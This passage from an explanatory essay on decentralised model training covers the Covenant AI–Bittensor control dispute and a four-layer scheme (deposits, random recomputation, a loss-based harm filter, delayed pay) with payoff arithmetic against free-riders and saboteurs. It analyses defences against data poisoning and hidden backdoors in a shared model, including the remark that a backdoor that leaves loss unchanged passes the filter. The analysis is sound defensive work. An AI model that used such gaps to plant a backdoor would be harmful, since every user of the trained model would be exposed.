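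The largest incident of 2026 was a dispute over control of Bittensor, not an attack on a model. On 9 April, Covenant AI, the organisation behind Covenant-72B, announced it was leaving the network. It accused Steeves, who co-wrote the Gauntlet paper, of keeping control over a supposedly decentralised network, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported. Bittensor's token, TAO, fell by 15% before partly recovering. Covenant AI also alleged that Steeves had suspended its emissions, but he said he had no power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

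Whoever was right, the dispute concerned people who ran the network, and Gauntlet tests only the workers. The dispute also shows how quickly the token's price can fall after bad news, which matters to anyone who might bet against it.

### One update through four layers

ORO studied contests from programming competitions to poker tournaments and concluded that those that resist gaming combine several independent defences that fail in different ways. A training network could do the same with four layers of defence. Suppose the network has 20 places per round, and a worker earns 10 tokens per round and spends 4 on compute. Nadia wants to contribute an update.

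To pass entry control, Nadia first locks up a deposit of 40 tokens, and the coordinator assigns her part of a fixed dataset. The deposit makes false identities expensive, since an attacker who wants 11 of the 20 places needs 440 tokens. The fixed dataset keeps out poisoned text. The drawbacks are that Nadia can't use her 40 tokens for anything else and the project can't learn from private data. Checking her identity would be a stronger barrier, but the network would no longer be permissionless.

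Nadia then trains and uploads her update. The coordinator waits until uploads close, then chooses one worker in ten at random and repeats each chosen worker's whole round. This computation check targets free-riders. Someone who invents an update passes 90% of the time and otherwise loses the deposit, for an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 tokens, compared with 6 for honest work.

The check adds a tenth to computing costs, and the arithmetic needed to make results match exactly slows everyone down. Nadia must also use the prescribed method, whereas under Gauntlet she could earn more by improving on it. If her optimiser carries information over from earlier rounds, as in Covenant-72B, she must also hand over that information when the coordinator picks her.

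A saboteur with an outside gain of 50 tokens would still make an average of 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 40 = 50 tokens per harmful update. The third layer, a harm filter, therefore scales every update to the median length and rejects those that raise the loss on a random sample of text. This stops crude sabotage whatever the motive. However, the filter must test every update, may reject honest work on rare subjects, and lets through a backdoor that does not raise the loss.

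The last layer is delayed payment. Nadia gets her 10 tokens 100 rounds later, or about 35 hours at Covenant-72B's pace, if she hasn't failed a later test or lost a Verde-style dispute by then. Once she has worked for 100 rounds, the network owes her 1,000 tokens. A cheat in her position would risk losing these and the deposit, for an average loss of 0.1 × 1,040 = 104 tokens. A cheat who stood to gain 50 tokens from sabotage would then end up 50 tokens worse off on average. Sabotage would earn more than honest work only if the gain exceeded about 112 tokens.

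The delay also deters workers who behave well for a while and then stop training. But Nadia has to wait for her money, and a false alarm could cost her 1,040 tokens. Someone who stands to make thousands by betting against the token would accept that loss. If a test finds a backdoor 80 rounds after an attacker inserted it, the coordinator can still withhold the attacker's pay, but it must restore an earlier copy of the model, and everyone loses about 28 hours of training.
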